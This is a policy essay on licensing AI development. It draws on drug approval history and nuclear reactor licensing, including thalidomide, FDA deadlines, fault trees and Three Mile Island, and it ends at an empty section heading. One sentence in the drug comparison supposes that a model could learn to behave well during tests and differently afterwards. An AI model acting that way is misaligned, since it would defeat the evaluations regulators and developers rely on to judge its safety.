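# Licensing and permit regimes for AI development, and whether they work

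## What a license is meant to do, and how it can become paperwork

A licensing regime is a body of law that forbids an activity until a public authority permits it. Governments license doctors, nuclear reactors, new drugs and exports of sensitive technology, and since 2023 legislators, researchers and some heads of AI companies have proposed licensing the most capable AI systems as well. Licensing is meant to have someone outside the company examine a product before it can hurt anyone, and stop it if it is too dangerous. But the examiner may end up reviewing documents about the product instead, and a company can complete every form and review without making its product any safer.

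Most licensing regimes involve some procedural compliance and some substantive control. Procedural compliance means doing and documenting the required steps, whether or not this reduces risk. Substantive control means that a regulator's decisions, based on findings about the hazard, change what a company builds, releases or stops. The two can look identical to outsiders for years.

### Who waits for whom

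Strictly speaking, a license is permission from a public authority to do something that would be unlawful without it. The authority can refuse the license, attach conditions to it, or revoke it. A permit is a license for one activity or project, such as a single experiment. The terms used in statutes don't reliably follow these distinctions. For federal administrative procedure, the U.S. Code (2020) defines "license" to include permits, certificates, approvals, charters, memberships and registrations. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) points out that pesticide "registration" in the United States is in practice a license, because the Environmental Protection Agency weighs a pesticide's costs and benefits before approving it.

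Under a license, a company must wait for the authority's approval before it goes ahead. Under registration, it only has to tell the authority who it is and what it is doing, and officials who object must act afterwards. Registration therefore gives a government information without a veto, and the quality of that information depends on enforcement. US law, for example, requires the sponsors of clinical trials to record their results in a federal database. Guha and colleagues cite a study in which almost 55% of a sample of trials broke the reporting rules. Late reporting could cost thousands of dollars a day, but officials had avoided punishing anyone.

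Certification is a statement by a public or private body that a person or product meets a standard. By itself, it doesn't require anyone to wait, though customers may choose to wait until a product is certified. Once the law bars uncertified products from the market, the certificate is a license, even if it is still called a certificate.

AI proposals most often borrow a form of licensing called approval regulation. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for such a scheme, defines it as a rule under which a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases develop it, without a regulator's explicit approval, based on experiments that demonstrate the product's safety. The applicant runs these tests to the regulator's standard. US regulators approve drugs and aircraft designs this way. The regulator may also face a deadline. The 1938 US drug law gave the Food and Drug Administration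 only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug. A short deadline puts time pressure on the regulator to find any fault.

### What there is to license in AI

An AI model of the kind discussed here consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how it responds to a user's input. During training, computers in a data center process enormous amounts of text and other data and gradually adjust the weights to improve the model's predictions. The developer is the organization that trains the model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Proposed rules often identify such models by a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the rule applies.

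Release means making the model available outside the company. A developer that offers the model as an online service and keeps the weights can still change or withdraw it. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with a copy can run and alter the model, and nobody can recall the copies.

A government could require a license at several points in AI development. It could license the company based on its competence and good management, much as it licenses doctors. That license would cover everything the company does, but regulators would learn little from it about any particular model. The government could also license the facility. Microsoft's plan for AI regulation, which Guha and colleagues describe, would have licensed data centers along with the large models inside them. Or it could require a permit for each training run or each release.

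Licensing before training and licensing before release each have a drawback. Before training, there is no model to test, so the regulator has to rely on forecasts and the developer's precautions. Before release, the regulator can test the model, but some of the danger is already present. *Certified Safe* notes that the weights amount to a single computer file, and a thief who copies it gets the model without paying to train it. A developer may also use a model inside the company and never release it. *Certified Safe* therefore proposes two gates, one before training and one before deployment. The first is mostly about security and planning, and the second is mostly about evidence from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do.

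### Three ways to write a duty

A license has to rest on a duty that an applicant can either meet or fail to meet. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort such duties by the stage of a company's work they address. A technology-based rule prescribes the equipment or the steps. A performance-based rule sets a result, such as a limit on the amount of a chemical in factory air, and lets the company choose how to achieve it. A management-based rule addresses planning. The company must study its own hazards, write a plan to control them and, under most such rules, follow that plan.

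Food safety is one example. Federal inspectors in US meat plants traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, a method known as "poke and sniff" that is ineffective for finding bacteria. Rules issued in 1996 required each plant to chart its production from start to finish, identify the points where it could remove or reduce a hazard, set its own limit for each point, monitor it, and correct any breach. Plants did not need advance approval of their plans.

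On this account, a performance rule works if the regulator can measure the harmful output cheaply. If companies are much alike and their technology is stable, the regulator can work out a good method once and prescribe it to everyone. Where neither condition holds, management duties have the strongest case, since the companies know far more than the government about how their operations cause harm. Regulators of poorly understood hazards also tend to choose management duties because they can nearly always demand a plan, even when they cannot set a numerical limit for something nobody can measure or prescribe a method for a technology that will look different next year.

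Frontier AI seems to be such a case. Machine learning researchers have no agreed way to quantify a property like catastrophic risk, as Guha and colleagues observe, and the technology is far from stable. Developers have already begun voluntarily writing management plans, which they call safety frameworks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) reports that it is often unclear whether the companies adhere to them.

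Management duties can still be useful, and Coglianese and Lazer model their success as a question of incentives. A firm first decides whether to spend money on planning, and then whether to carry out the plan, whose payoff it learns only by planning. Without regulation, it will plan if the expected payoff exceeds the cost of planning, and carry out the plan if the actual payoff is positive. They think the most common case is that neither condition holds, so the regulator needs penalties and a real chance of detecting violations at both stages. Firms will write good plans but not carry them out if the regulator can judge only the planning, and will carry out whichever plan is cheapest if it can judge only the follow-through.

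One of their footnotes gives the example of a firm that sees a 10% chance that studying its operations will reveal a saving of $1 million. The study is worth doing if it costs less than $100,000. But if there is also a 10% chance that the study uncovers a problem the regulator will force the firm to spend $2 million fixing, the expected value drops to minus $100,000, and the firm is better off not looking. A rule that makes developers act on any dangerous ability they find in a model discourages them from looking in the same way, unless it also requires them to search and lets somebody check how hard they searched.

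The record of such duties is mixed. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to draw up plans for using less, but does not require them to follow the plans. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. That is encouraging, although "at least some" is a low bar and cutting chemical use often saves money anyway. The meat plants had a weaker private incentive, because contamination is hard to trace to a particular plant. The US General Accounting Office found in 2002 that the inspectors present in every plant typically lacked the expertise to evaluate the plans. The Department of Agriculture also tested for *E. coli* and *Salmonella*, so it had some evidence beyond the plans.

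### How compliance goes hollow

In *Working Law* (2016), the sociologist Lauren Edelman describes how companies came to shape the meaning of US civil rights law, through a mechanism that transfers easily to other fields. It begins with an ambiguous statute, one that forbids discrimination but does not spell out what an employer has to do. Employers respond with visible measures such as written policies and grievance procedures, many of which are largely symbolic. Lawyers and personnel managers spread these as good practice. Judges need some sign of whether an employer has complied, and they begin to accept the existence of a procedure without asking whether it works, so the companies' own idea of compliance becomes the legal standard.

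A license can become paperwork without anyone being corrupt or even cynical. *Let's Talk* (2019), which applies Edelman's work to financial regulation, identifies three conditions that contribute to this process: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and legal intermediaries who interpret the rules for companies. AI regulation could easily have all three. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019) accepts Edelman's mechanism but argues that turning law into management routine is not always harmful. A routine adopted for show can end up giving someone inside the company the standing to object.

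Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) is the classic warning that verification can become a ritual, as *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) summarizes it. The 2026 paper gives an example from scientific publishing. A reviewer learns something about the work by running the author's code and keeping the logs, but an author can answer a checklist's request for justification with a good paragraph even if the work is poor.

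A poorly designed audit can be worse than none when people rely on it, because it can lend credibility to a system that does not deserve it. Researchers call this "audit washing". *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) traces part of the problem to the standards that auditors follow, and gives New York City's law on hiring software as an example. An audit can satisfy that law and still assess bias incompletely.

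People often confuse regulatory capture with hollow compliance, but they are different complaints. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Licensing is an obvious candidate, since established firms can afford its costs and newcomers may not be able to. Stigler's idea has been enormously influential, but Carpenter and Moss argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that its influence somewhat exceeds the evidence for it. They define capture as regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly directs away from the public interest and toward its own. To establish capture, a critic has to give an account of the public interest that could be proved wrong, show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's, and show that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly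 caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Many famous pieces of evidence don't meet this standard. In an 1892 letter, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of federal railroad regulation. He argued that the new commission satisfied the public clamor for supervision while supervising almost in name only. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of early capture. As Carpenter and Moss remark, it proves only that one interested observer expected the commission to side with the railroads, not that it did.

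Their standard may be too strict. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls it exceptionally demanding and notes that they admit probably no case meets it without controversy. They also concede that it may lead them to miss real capture. But a strict standard is still useful, because different problems need different remedies. They distinguish weak capture, which reduces the benefit of regulation but leaves the public better off than it would be with none, from strong capture, which leaves the public worse off or calls for replacing the agency entirely. Weak capture is a reason to repair an agency. If the problem is instead that an honest inspector cannot tell a good plan from a bad one, the inspector needs training or a better test, and rules against cozy relations with industry won't help.

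### What approval tells the public

To illustrate that difference with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 companies each apply to release a product, and 100 of the products are dangerous. A review catches 60 of the dangerous ones and mistakenly refuses 90 of the 900 safe ones. That leaves 850 approved products, of which 40 are dangerous. The share of dangerous products falls from 10% of those submitted to about 4.7% of those approved, so approval is some evidence that a product is safe.

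Now suppose the reviewers check only whether the file is complete, and the files for dangerous products are complete just as often as the others. If they refuse 30% of each kind, 70 dangerous and 630 safe products go through, so dangerous products still make up 10% of those approved. If they refuse 80%, 20 dangerous and 180 safe products go through, and the share is again 10%. The refusals do reduce the number of dangerous products that reach the public, but refusing the same number of applications at random would reduce it just as much.

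In general, let d be the share of applicants that are dangerous, c the share of dangerous applicants that the review refuses, and w the share of safe applicants that it wrongly refuses. Then:

dangerous share of approved = d(1 − c) / [d(1 − c) + (1 − d)(1 − w)]

When c equals w, the expression reduces to d and approval carries no information. When c is smaller than w, the approved group is worse than the applicants as a whole. This could happen if a review rejected applicants who candidly reported problems and approved those who had never looked for any.

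| Dangerous among 1,000 applicants | Dangerous ones refused | Safe ones refused | Approved: dangerous / safe | Dangerous share of approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 10% | 40 / 810 | 4.7% |
| 100 | 30% | 30% | 70 / 630 | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 20% | 90 / 720 | 11.1% |
| 10 | 60% | 10% | 4 / 891 | 0.4% |

Refusals also do harm when they block safe products. In the first row, the regulator blocks 90 safe products to stop 60 dangerous ones. Ignoring the cost of the review and the delay for everyone else, this is worthwhile only if the average harm from a dangerous product is more than 1.5 times the average benefit of a safe one. In the last row, where danger is rare, the same quality of review blocks 99 safe products to stop 6, so the harm must be more than 16.5 times the benefit. That may be a reasonable tradeoff for something that could kill thousands of people, but it would be absurd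 for a minor update to a chatbot.

In practice, nobody can simply look up the values of c and w. An accident may reveal that a product was wrongly approved, but nothing reveals a wrongful refusal, because nobody ever uses the product. The calculation also assumes that applicants don't change their behavior in response to the licensing process, and real ones do. Fear of refusal can lead a company to fix its product before applying, or to drop it, and this effect may well matter more than the refusals themselves. But it depends on the same condition, because a company has reason to build something safer only if that is the easiest way to pass.

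### Six questions to ask of a licensing regime

1. Is the hazard measurable? If it is, a regulator can demand a result. If not, the license will tend to rest on plans and procedures, and c may drift toward w without anyone noticing.

2. Who produces the evidence? Under approval regulation the applicant does, which saves public money and puts the work where the knowledge is. It also lets the party with the most to gain decide how hard to look.

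3. Can the regulator check it? This takes access and expertise, and some allowance for bad faith. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the term "treaty-grade verification" for the top of the scale, meaning conclusions that hold up even if the audited company takes every opportunity to cut corners and deceive.

4. Can it refuse? The legal power is the easy part. An agency that has never turned anyone down may have excellent applicants, or it may lack the staff, the evidence or the political backing to say no.

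5. Does control continue after approval? Products change, and so do the ways people use them. Developers update AI models frequently, and users can extend a model's abilities after release by further training or by connecting it to other software. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests giving each finding a validity period, after which, or after a significant change to the system, the auditors would have to revisit it.

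6. Does it learn from failures? US makers of medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration, which uses the reports to look for risks that its earlier review missed. Without some such channel, a regulator has no way of finding out that its test never separated the dangerous applicants from the safe ones.

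## Drug approval: a license that rests on experiments

People who want a licensing agency for AI often point to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a company may sell a new drug. The company must first show by experiment that the drug is safe and effective. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, think the comparison has mostly relied on vague metaphors. It can be more exact, because researchers can count how many new drugs reach the market and how many of those later turn out to be dangerous.

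### From Elixir Sulfanilamide to thalidomide

Under the federal drug law of 1906, officials could inspect drugs already on sale and remove bad ones, but a manufacturer didn't need permission to start selling. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee dissolved an antibacterial drug, sulfanilamide, in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, and sold the mixture as Elixir Sulfanilamide. The company had checked its flavor but not its toxicity. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Selling an untested medicine was not a federal offense, so officials relied on a charge of misbranding, because an "elixir" by convention contains alcohol and this one didn't.

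Under the 1938 law, a manufacturer had to submit evidence of safety before selling a drug. But if the FDA did not act within 60 days, the drug automatically became legal to sell (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, 1978). The FDA could extend the review to at most 180 days.

On September 12, 1960, the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that West Germans had been buying without a prescription since 1957 and that many women took for nausea in pregnancy. The application came with glowing reports from Europe. The FDA considered it routine and gave it to its newest medical officer, Frances Kelsey, according to the historian Cheryl Warsh (2018). Kelsey couldn't order new experiments, but she could find the evidence of safety inadequate and send the application back, which restarted the review period. She, a chemist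 and a second pharmacologist judged it "incomplete in many respects", according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), and she kept asking for more data for over a year. In November 1961 German doctors linked thalidomide to an epidemic of babies born with missing or shortened limbs. The drug had harmed thousands of children, nearly all of them outside the United States.

Kelsey deserved the medal President Kennedy gave her, but the FDA had neither rejected thalidomide nor discovered what it did to a fetus. The libertarian Cato Institute (2024) points out that the review was still under way and sees no reason to think the agency wouldn't eventually have approved the drug. It also quotes two drug researchers who believe that even the stricter law of 1962 would have let thalidomide through. Rodents, the usual test animals, are largely insensitive to it. Delay protected Americans because the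 harm appeared first in other countries, where people were already taking the drug. That protection was incomplete, since Merrell had given thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors as an experimental drug and the law barely regulated such distribution.

Congress closed that gap in 1962 and went much further. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) sets out the main changes. A company now had to prove that a drug was effective for its claimed use as well as safe. It also had to submit its plans for human trials to the FDA, which could alter or stop them. Congress removed the time limit on the FDA's review, so a drug was no longer approved automatically if the agency didn't respond. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* describes how the agency also had to reassess more than 3,400 drugs that it had approved on safety evidence alone.

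### A modern application

A company first tests a compound in the laboratory and in animals. Before giving it to people, the company sends the FDA the results and a plan for the first human trial. The trial may begin if the agency doesn't object within 30 days.

In phase 1, researchers give the drug to perhaps 20 to 100 people, usually healthy volunteers, to find out what dose the body tolerates. In phase 2, they try it on up to several hundred patients with the disease. In phase 3, they typically assign 300 to 3,000 patients at random to the new drug or a comparison treatment.

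The company and the agency usually agree before phase 3 begins on the endpoint, the result that will decide whether the trial succeeds, such as the number of deaths within a year. Without that agreement, a company could measure 20 things and report the one that came out well. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of looking good on each of 20 independent measures, it has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of looking good on at least one.

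After the trials, the company files a new drug application. FDA reviewers receive data on individual patients as well as the company's summary, so they can rerun the analysis. Inspectors visit the factory and some of the trial sites. If the agency approves the drug, it does so for a particular use and dose. The label states both, along with the known risks, and the company may advertise only the effects it has proved. Doctors can still prescribe the drug for other purposes.

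Even a large trial can miss rare injuries. If none of *n* patients suffers a certain injury, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, since a higher rate would have produced at least one case more than 95% of the time. For 3,000 patients, that limit is 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a drug taken by 10 million people would injure 10,000 of them. Trial patients also tend to differ in health from those who use the drug later, as the National Academies stressed in *The Future of Drug Safety*. The FDA therefore collects reports of injuries after approval and can require further studies, change the label or take the drug off the market.

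### What the veto does before anyone applies

Carpenter and Ezell argue that under approval regulation the required tests and the veto strengthen each other. The regulator usually wants more evidence than the company would need to convince itself, so the company runs more trials than it otherwise would, and runs them the way the regulator requires. Most of the regime's cost comes from those trials, not from the agency's decision. The company will also apply again, since new drugs earn more than old ones, partly because patents expire. Even a very profitable firm therefore needs the agency's good opinion for its next product.

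Most drugs that fail do so before the agency makes a final decision. In the 1950s, about two of every three compounds that entered human trials failed to reach the market. By the 1970s, more than nine in ten failed, according to estimates that Grabowski and colleagues collected. Regulation was not the only reason, but because most failures come before the final decision, a low rate of formal refusals is weak evidence that a regulator is lenient.

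The FDA often approves a drug on the understanding that the company will carry out further studies after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite an analysis of 85 such commitments for drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled 26 and submitted another 8 for review. Some of these studies are hard to run, because patients who can get a drug from a pharmacy have little reason to join a trial. Still, companies do finish the trials on which approval depends, and the FDA's veto is very likely part of the reason.

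### Did the 1962 law keep out bad drugs, or just drugs?

Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with a new active compound each year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how much of the fall came from the 1962 amendments, Peltzman fitted an equation to the years 1948 to 1962. It predicted the number of new drugs from prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already available. Projected past 1962, the equation gave about 41 new drugs a year, some 25 more than companies introduced. Peltzman attributed the whole gap to the amendments.

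A fall in the number of new drugs would be good news if the missing drugs were useless. To test this, Peltzman checked whether expert buyers had avoided new drugs before 1962. He found that hospitals had been slow to adopt them rather than selective. New drugs took only 5.6% of hospital sales in their categories in the first year, against 14% outside hospitals, but three years later the hospital share had doubled to 11.8%. Evaluations by the American Medical Association gave the law more support. Peltzman read them as casting doubt on the effectiveness of 8 of 80 drugs from 1960–62, against 2 of 94 from 1964–70. But he calculated that the savings on bad drugs were small compared with the value of the good ones lost, and he estimated the law's net cost as equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

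Peltzman thought the data would have looked much the same under "an arbitrary marketing quota". He was claiming that the regime kept out good and bad drugs at about the same rate, which means that *c* roughly equals *w* in the approval formula given earlier.

The weak point in Peltzman's argument is attributing the gap to the law. His equation contains nothing about the state of the science, so it counts anything else that changed after 1962 as an effect of the law. Grabowski and colleagues list other possible causes: researchers may have already made the easy discoveries, toxicology had become more sophisticated and expensive, and thalidomide had frightened doctors and drug companies. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate hearing that even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing", fewer risky drugs would have entered testing.

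Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain. British companies drew on the same science, and thalidomide had directly affected the country, but Britain did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the British decline reflects every cause of the American decline except US regulation, then regulation roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. Using regressions, they estimated a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, which is more than a third of the total rise in cost. This may be an underestimate, because Britain also tightened its rules somewhat in 1963 and British companies developed drugs with the US market in mind.

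The value of the lost drugs is harder to settle. By 1984 the review of older drugs had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, according to Knowledge (XXG)'s *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation*, a copy of the Wikipedia article. That is nearly a third, far more than you would expect from Peltzman's figures. The two counts aren't directly comparable, since Peltzman considered only new compounds, while many older products were combinations of existing ones. His paper also leaves out safety, so the "tax" doesn't account for any disasters the law prevented.

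### Approving against the clock

By the 1980s the main complaint about the FDA was that it was slow. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees and hire reviewers with the money. In return, the agency had to meet deadlines for nine in ten applications. The deadline was 12 months for a standard drug, later cut to 10, and 6 months for a priority drug. The median approval time fell from 29 months in 1987 to 17 months within two years of the law, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a 2016 review for emergency physicians.

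Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. In the original analysis, 14% of these drugs had such problems, compared with 3% of other drugs. After a dispute with the FDA over the data, the revised figures were 15% and 5%, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Carpenter admitted that the team had left out four or five warnings and said that the agency had also missed many.

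A later, larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), examined the timing of 1,034 approvals between 1950 and 2008. Once the six-month deadline existed, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in month six as in month four. The approval rate then dropped almost twelvefold by month eight. There was no such spike before the deadline existed. Among 337 drugs submitted from 1993 to 2006, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new boxed warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label. They had 6.92 times the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons, but withdrawals are rare, so that figure rests on few cases.

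None of this evidence comes from a randomized experiment, and difficult drugs may both take longer to review and cause more safety problems. But if that were the whole explanation, drugs that missed the deadline should have done at least as badly, and they did better, according to a summary of the 2008 study in a medical newsletter's *News Briefs*. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) finds a similar pattern without formal deadlines. Approvals around the world surge in December and before major holidays, and the drugs approved in those surges have more reported hospitalizations and deaths. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage is greatest in the last stages of review, when officials should be working out the warnings and the plan for managing risks.

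### Vioxx and aducanumab

The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx at the deadline, in 1999. The trials showed that it relieved pain, but they did not settle how it affected the heart. In 2000 a trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients found several times as many heart attacks with Vioxx as with an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck, the manufacturer, argued that naproxen was protecting the heart. The FDA could not then order a new warning, and it took until April 2002 to negotiate one. A later trial, meant to show that Vioxx prevented colon polyps, found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes with the drug as with a placebo, and Merck withdrew it in September 2004. By then millions of people had taken it. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA power to require label changes and further safety studies.

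Aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, failed in another way. Biogen stopped both of its large trials in 2019, when an interim analysis suggested that neither would succeed. A later analysis found a small benefit at the high dose in one trial and none in the other. None of the FDA's outside advisers voted to accept the favorable trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. The agency approved it anyway in June 2021 because it cleared amyloid plaques from the brain. The plaques were a surrogate endpoint, a measurement used in place of what patients care about, in this case memory and independence. Medicare declined to pay for the drug outside clinical trials, and Biogen gave it up in 2024.

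The evidence that Vioxx was harmful arrived after approval, and the agency was slow and poorly equipped to act on it. Officials reviewing aducanumab already had the trial evidence, but they approved the drug because it reduced amyloid plaque, a surrogate for clinical benefit. Relying on surrogates is sometimes justified, since waiting for deaths can take years. AI evaluations are surrogates too. A model's score on a test of biology knowledge stands in for the help it would give someone trying to make a weapon, and a regulator who relies on the score needs some reason to think it predicts that help.

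### What carries over to AI

Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make drug approval workable. The FDA knows what the product is and who makes it, can see that it is being tested, and has a good idea of what injuries to look for. The agency did not start out with all of these. Before 1962, companies could give experimental drugs to doctors with little oversight. The requirement to submit trial plans made those experiments visible. Clinical trials and the statistics behind them developed alongside the agency, over what Carpenter and Ezell call the better part of a century. They do not argue that AI could never meet these conditions.

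The first difficulty is that developers and customers keep changing AI models after release, whereas every pill of an approved drug contains the same molecule. It is unclear how much change makes a new product that needs a new license. The FDA can also pool reports from thousands of patients because they all took the same drug, but reports about differently modified models may be impossible to combine. *Certified Safe* notes that the FDA had approved over 800 AI-enabled medical devices by May 2024, so software can go through this kind of approval. But each device has a defined medical use, and a general-purpose model doesn't.

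AI regulators may also not know what kind of harm to expect. A drug reviewer knows to check for liver damage and how to measure it. People can name some possible AI disasters but cannot give their probabilities, and there may be others that nobody has imagined. Developers use red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior from a model. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests of financial institutions before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Drug regulators once had the same problem. Merrell had no evidence that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy, and regulators learned from the disaster what to test for, which is a poor way to learn about a hazard that could kill a very large number of people. Unlike a drug, a model might also learn in training to behave well during tests and differently afterwards.

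Harm from AI can also spread further than harm from a drug. A bad drug mostly injures the people who take it or their unborn children, and a rejected compound is harmless in storage. But someone can steal a rejected model, or build a similar one in a country with looser rules, and use it against people who never touched it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think that international agreement on minimum rules matters far more for AI than for drugs. A cautious country could keep its own citizens mostly safe from thalidomide, but its caution would not protect them from an attack planned with a model that another country has released. It is somewhat encouraging that European drug regulators moved toward the stricter American standard.

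Better laws could help with much of this, but AI would still have no equivalent of a dose or a trial population. A drug trial shows that a particular amount is acceptably safe for a particular kind of patient, whereas users set a general-purpose model tasks that no tester foresaw. Drug trials also depend on harms that strike some fraction of patients, so that researchers can estimate the rate from a limited number of injuries. Carpenter and Ezell consider the lack of large samples and well-defined risks perhaps the greatest obstacle to copying the FDA. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that a model's chance of causing a catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000 per year would take about 3,000 independent years of use without one. Nuclear regulators have a similar problem because reactors seldom melt down, so they try to calculate the risk instead.

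## Nuclear reactors: licensing a hazard that can be modeled

A reactor consists largely of pumps, valves, pipes and switches, which fail often enough for engineers to know their approximate failure rates. From these rates, engineers can estimate how likely the whole plant is to melt down. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's commercial reactors, had such an estimate years before the worst accident in its history but made little use of it.

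### How a reactor gets its license

Nuclear fuel stays dangerously hot after the chain reaction stops because its radioactive contents keep decaying. A reactor therefore needs cooling water even when it is off, and much of the safety review concerns whether that water will keep flowing.

Under the traditional procedure, a power company first applies for a construction permit, submitting a preliminary design and a study of the site. When the plant is nearly finished, the company applies for an operating license, and the NRC reviews the final design and the plans for running it. A company could spend billions of dollars before learning whether it could operate the plant. Since 1989 the NRC has also offered a combined license that covers both steps. In March 2026 it added a licensing route for any type of reactor. The NRC said in its announcement that the older rules are based on water-cooled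 designs, so developers of other types had to ask for exemptions.

The review has traditionally centered on design-basis accidents. These are specified accidents, such as a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe, that the plant must be able to survive without a serious release of radiation. The applicant must show this with calculations that assume one piece of safety equipment also fails. Since no list of accidents is complete, designers add defense in depth, several barriers that would all have to fail before the public was harmed. Metal tubes enclose the fuel, a thick steel vessel holds the core, and a containment building surrounds the vessel.

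A design-basis analysis shows whether a plant can survive a given accident, but not how likely the accident is. Engineers estimate that likelihood with probabilistic risk assessment. They draw an event tree, which starts from a mishap and branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. They estimate the odds at each branch with a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. The fault tree identifies minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of faults that can cause the failure (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*).

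In an invented example, a plant springs a leak once in 100 years. Either of two backup pumps can replace the lost water, and each fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 10,000. But they share a power supply, which fails one time in 1,000. The chance of losing cooling after a leak is therefore about 0.0001 + 0.001 = 0.0011. Multiplying by the yearly chance of a leak, 0.01, gives about 1 in 91,000 per year.

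| What the fault tree includes | Cooling fails when needed | Core damage, per reactor per year |
|---|---|---|
| One pump, power supply | 1.1% | 1 in 9,100 |
| Two pumps, power supply | 0.11% | 1 in 91,000 |
| Three pumps, power supply | 0.10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Two pumps, power supply, operator error | 2.1% | 1 in 4,700 |

A third pump hardly helps, because the shared power supply already accounts for most of the risk. The last row adds an operator who mistakenly turns off working pumps one time in 50, which makes core damage about 19 times as likely. For a country with 100 such reactors, analysts would predict core damage about once every 900 years if they left out the operator, and once every 47 years if they included the operator. The arithmetic is easy compared with identifying everything that belongs in the tree.

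### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and decided whether each plant was safe enough to license. The conflict between these roles became harder to ignore in the early 1970s, when some of the commission's own experts questioned the emergency cooling rules at public hearings. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission, gave licensing and inspection to the new NRC, and moved research and promotion to another agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy.

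The NRC inherited much of its predecessor's staff. Five years later, the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* found that some of the old agency's promotional attitude had survived. The commission, which President Carter had appointed, thought the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. But even a fully independent regulator could have made most of the mistakes the report described.

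### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve at the second Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania opened to reduce pressure and then stuck open. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A control-room light showed only that the system had signaled the valve to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. Emergency pumps came on automatically. The operators had been trained to worry about overfilling the system, and the water level in one tank seemed too high, so they cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core overheated and broke apart. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the core would have survived if the operators had left the pumps alone.

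Defense in depth mostly worked. Only 13 to 17 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, out of millions in the damaged reactor. The accident still cost at least $1 billion by the commission's estimate.

The NRC had licensed the plant 13 months earlier with several safety issues unresolved. Applicants had to analyze accidents in which one system failed, but not those in which two failed independently. Reviewers had concentrated on huge pipe breaks, which happen so fast that machines have to respond, and neglected small leaks, which give operators time to intervene and possibly make the accident worse. The NRC reviewed "safety-related" equipment strictly and exempted other equipment from most requirements, even if its failure could affect safety. The operators' training met NRC standards, which the Kemeny report called "shallow", according to Time's *Energy*.

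In September 1977, before the accident at Three Mile Island, the same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there also interfered with the emergency pumps, but the reactor was at only 9% power, and someone closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote that at full power the incident could well have damaged the fuel. An NRC official and an engineer at another utility raised similar concerns, but nobody warned the operators at Three Mile Island. The NRC collected large amounts of information about incidents but had no systematic way of looking for patterns in it.

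The NRC also had a 1974 risk assessment, done for the Atomic Energy Commission, which had found that small leaks were much more likely than the giant break that licensing focused on and could have the same consequences. The Kemeny Commission said that, by the study's figures, the industry should have expected an accident like Three Mile Island within the roughly 400 reactor-years it had already operated. The NRC had not used the study systematically in its design reviews.

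The Kemeny Commission complained that "the satisfaction of regulatory requirements is equated with safety". The nuclear rules were so long and detailed that companies and inspectors spent their effort on meeting them, and inspectors often relied on the companies' own records instead of checking for themselves. In Edelman's account of civil rights law, by contrast, compliance became superficial because the law was vague.

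### Inspectors at the plant, and the industry's own reviewers

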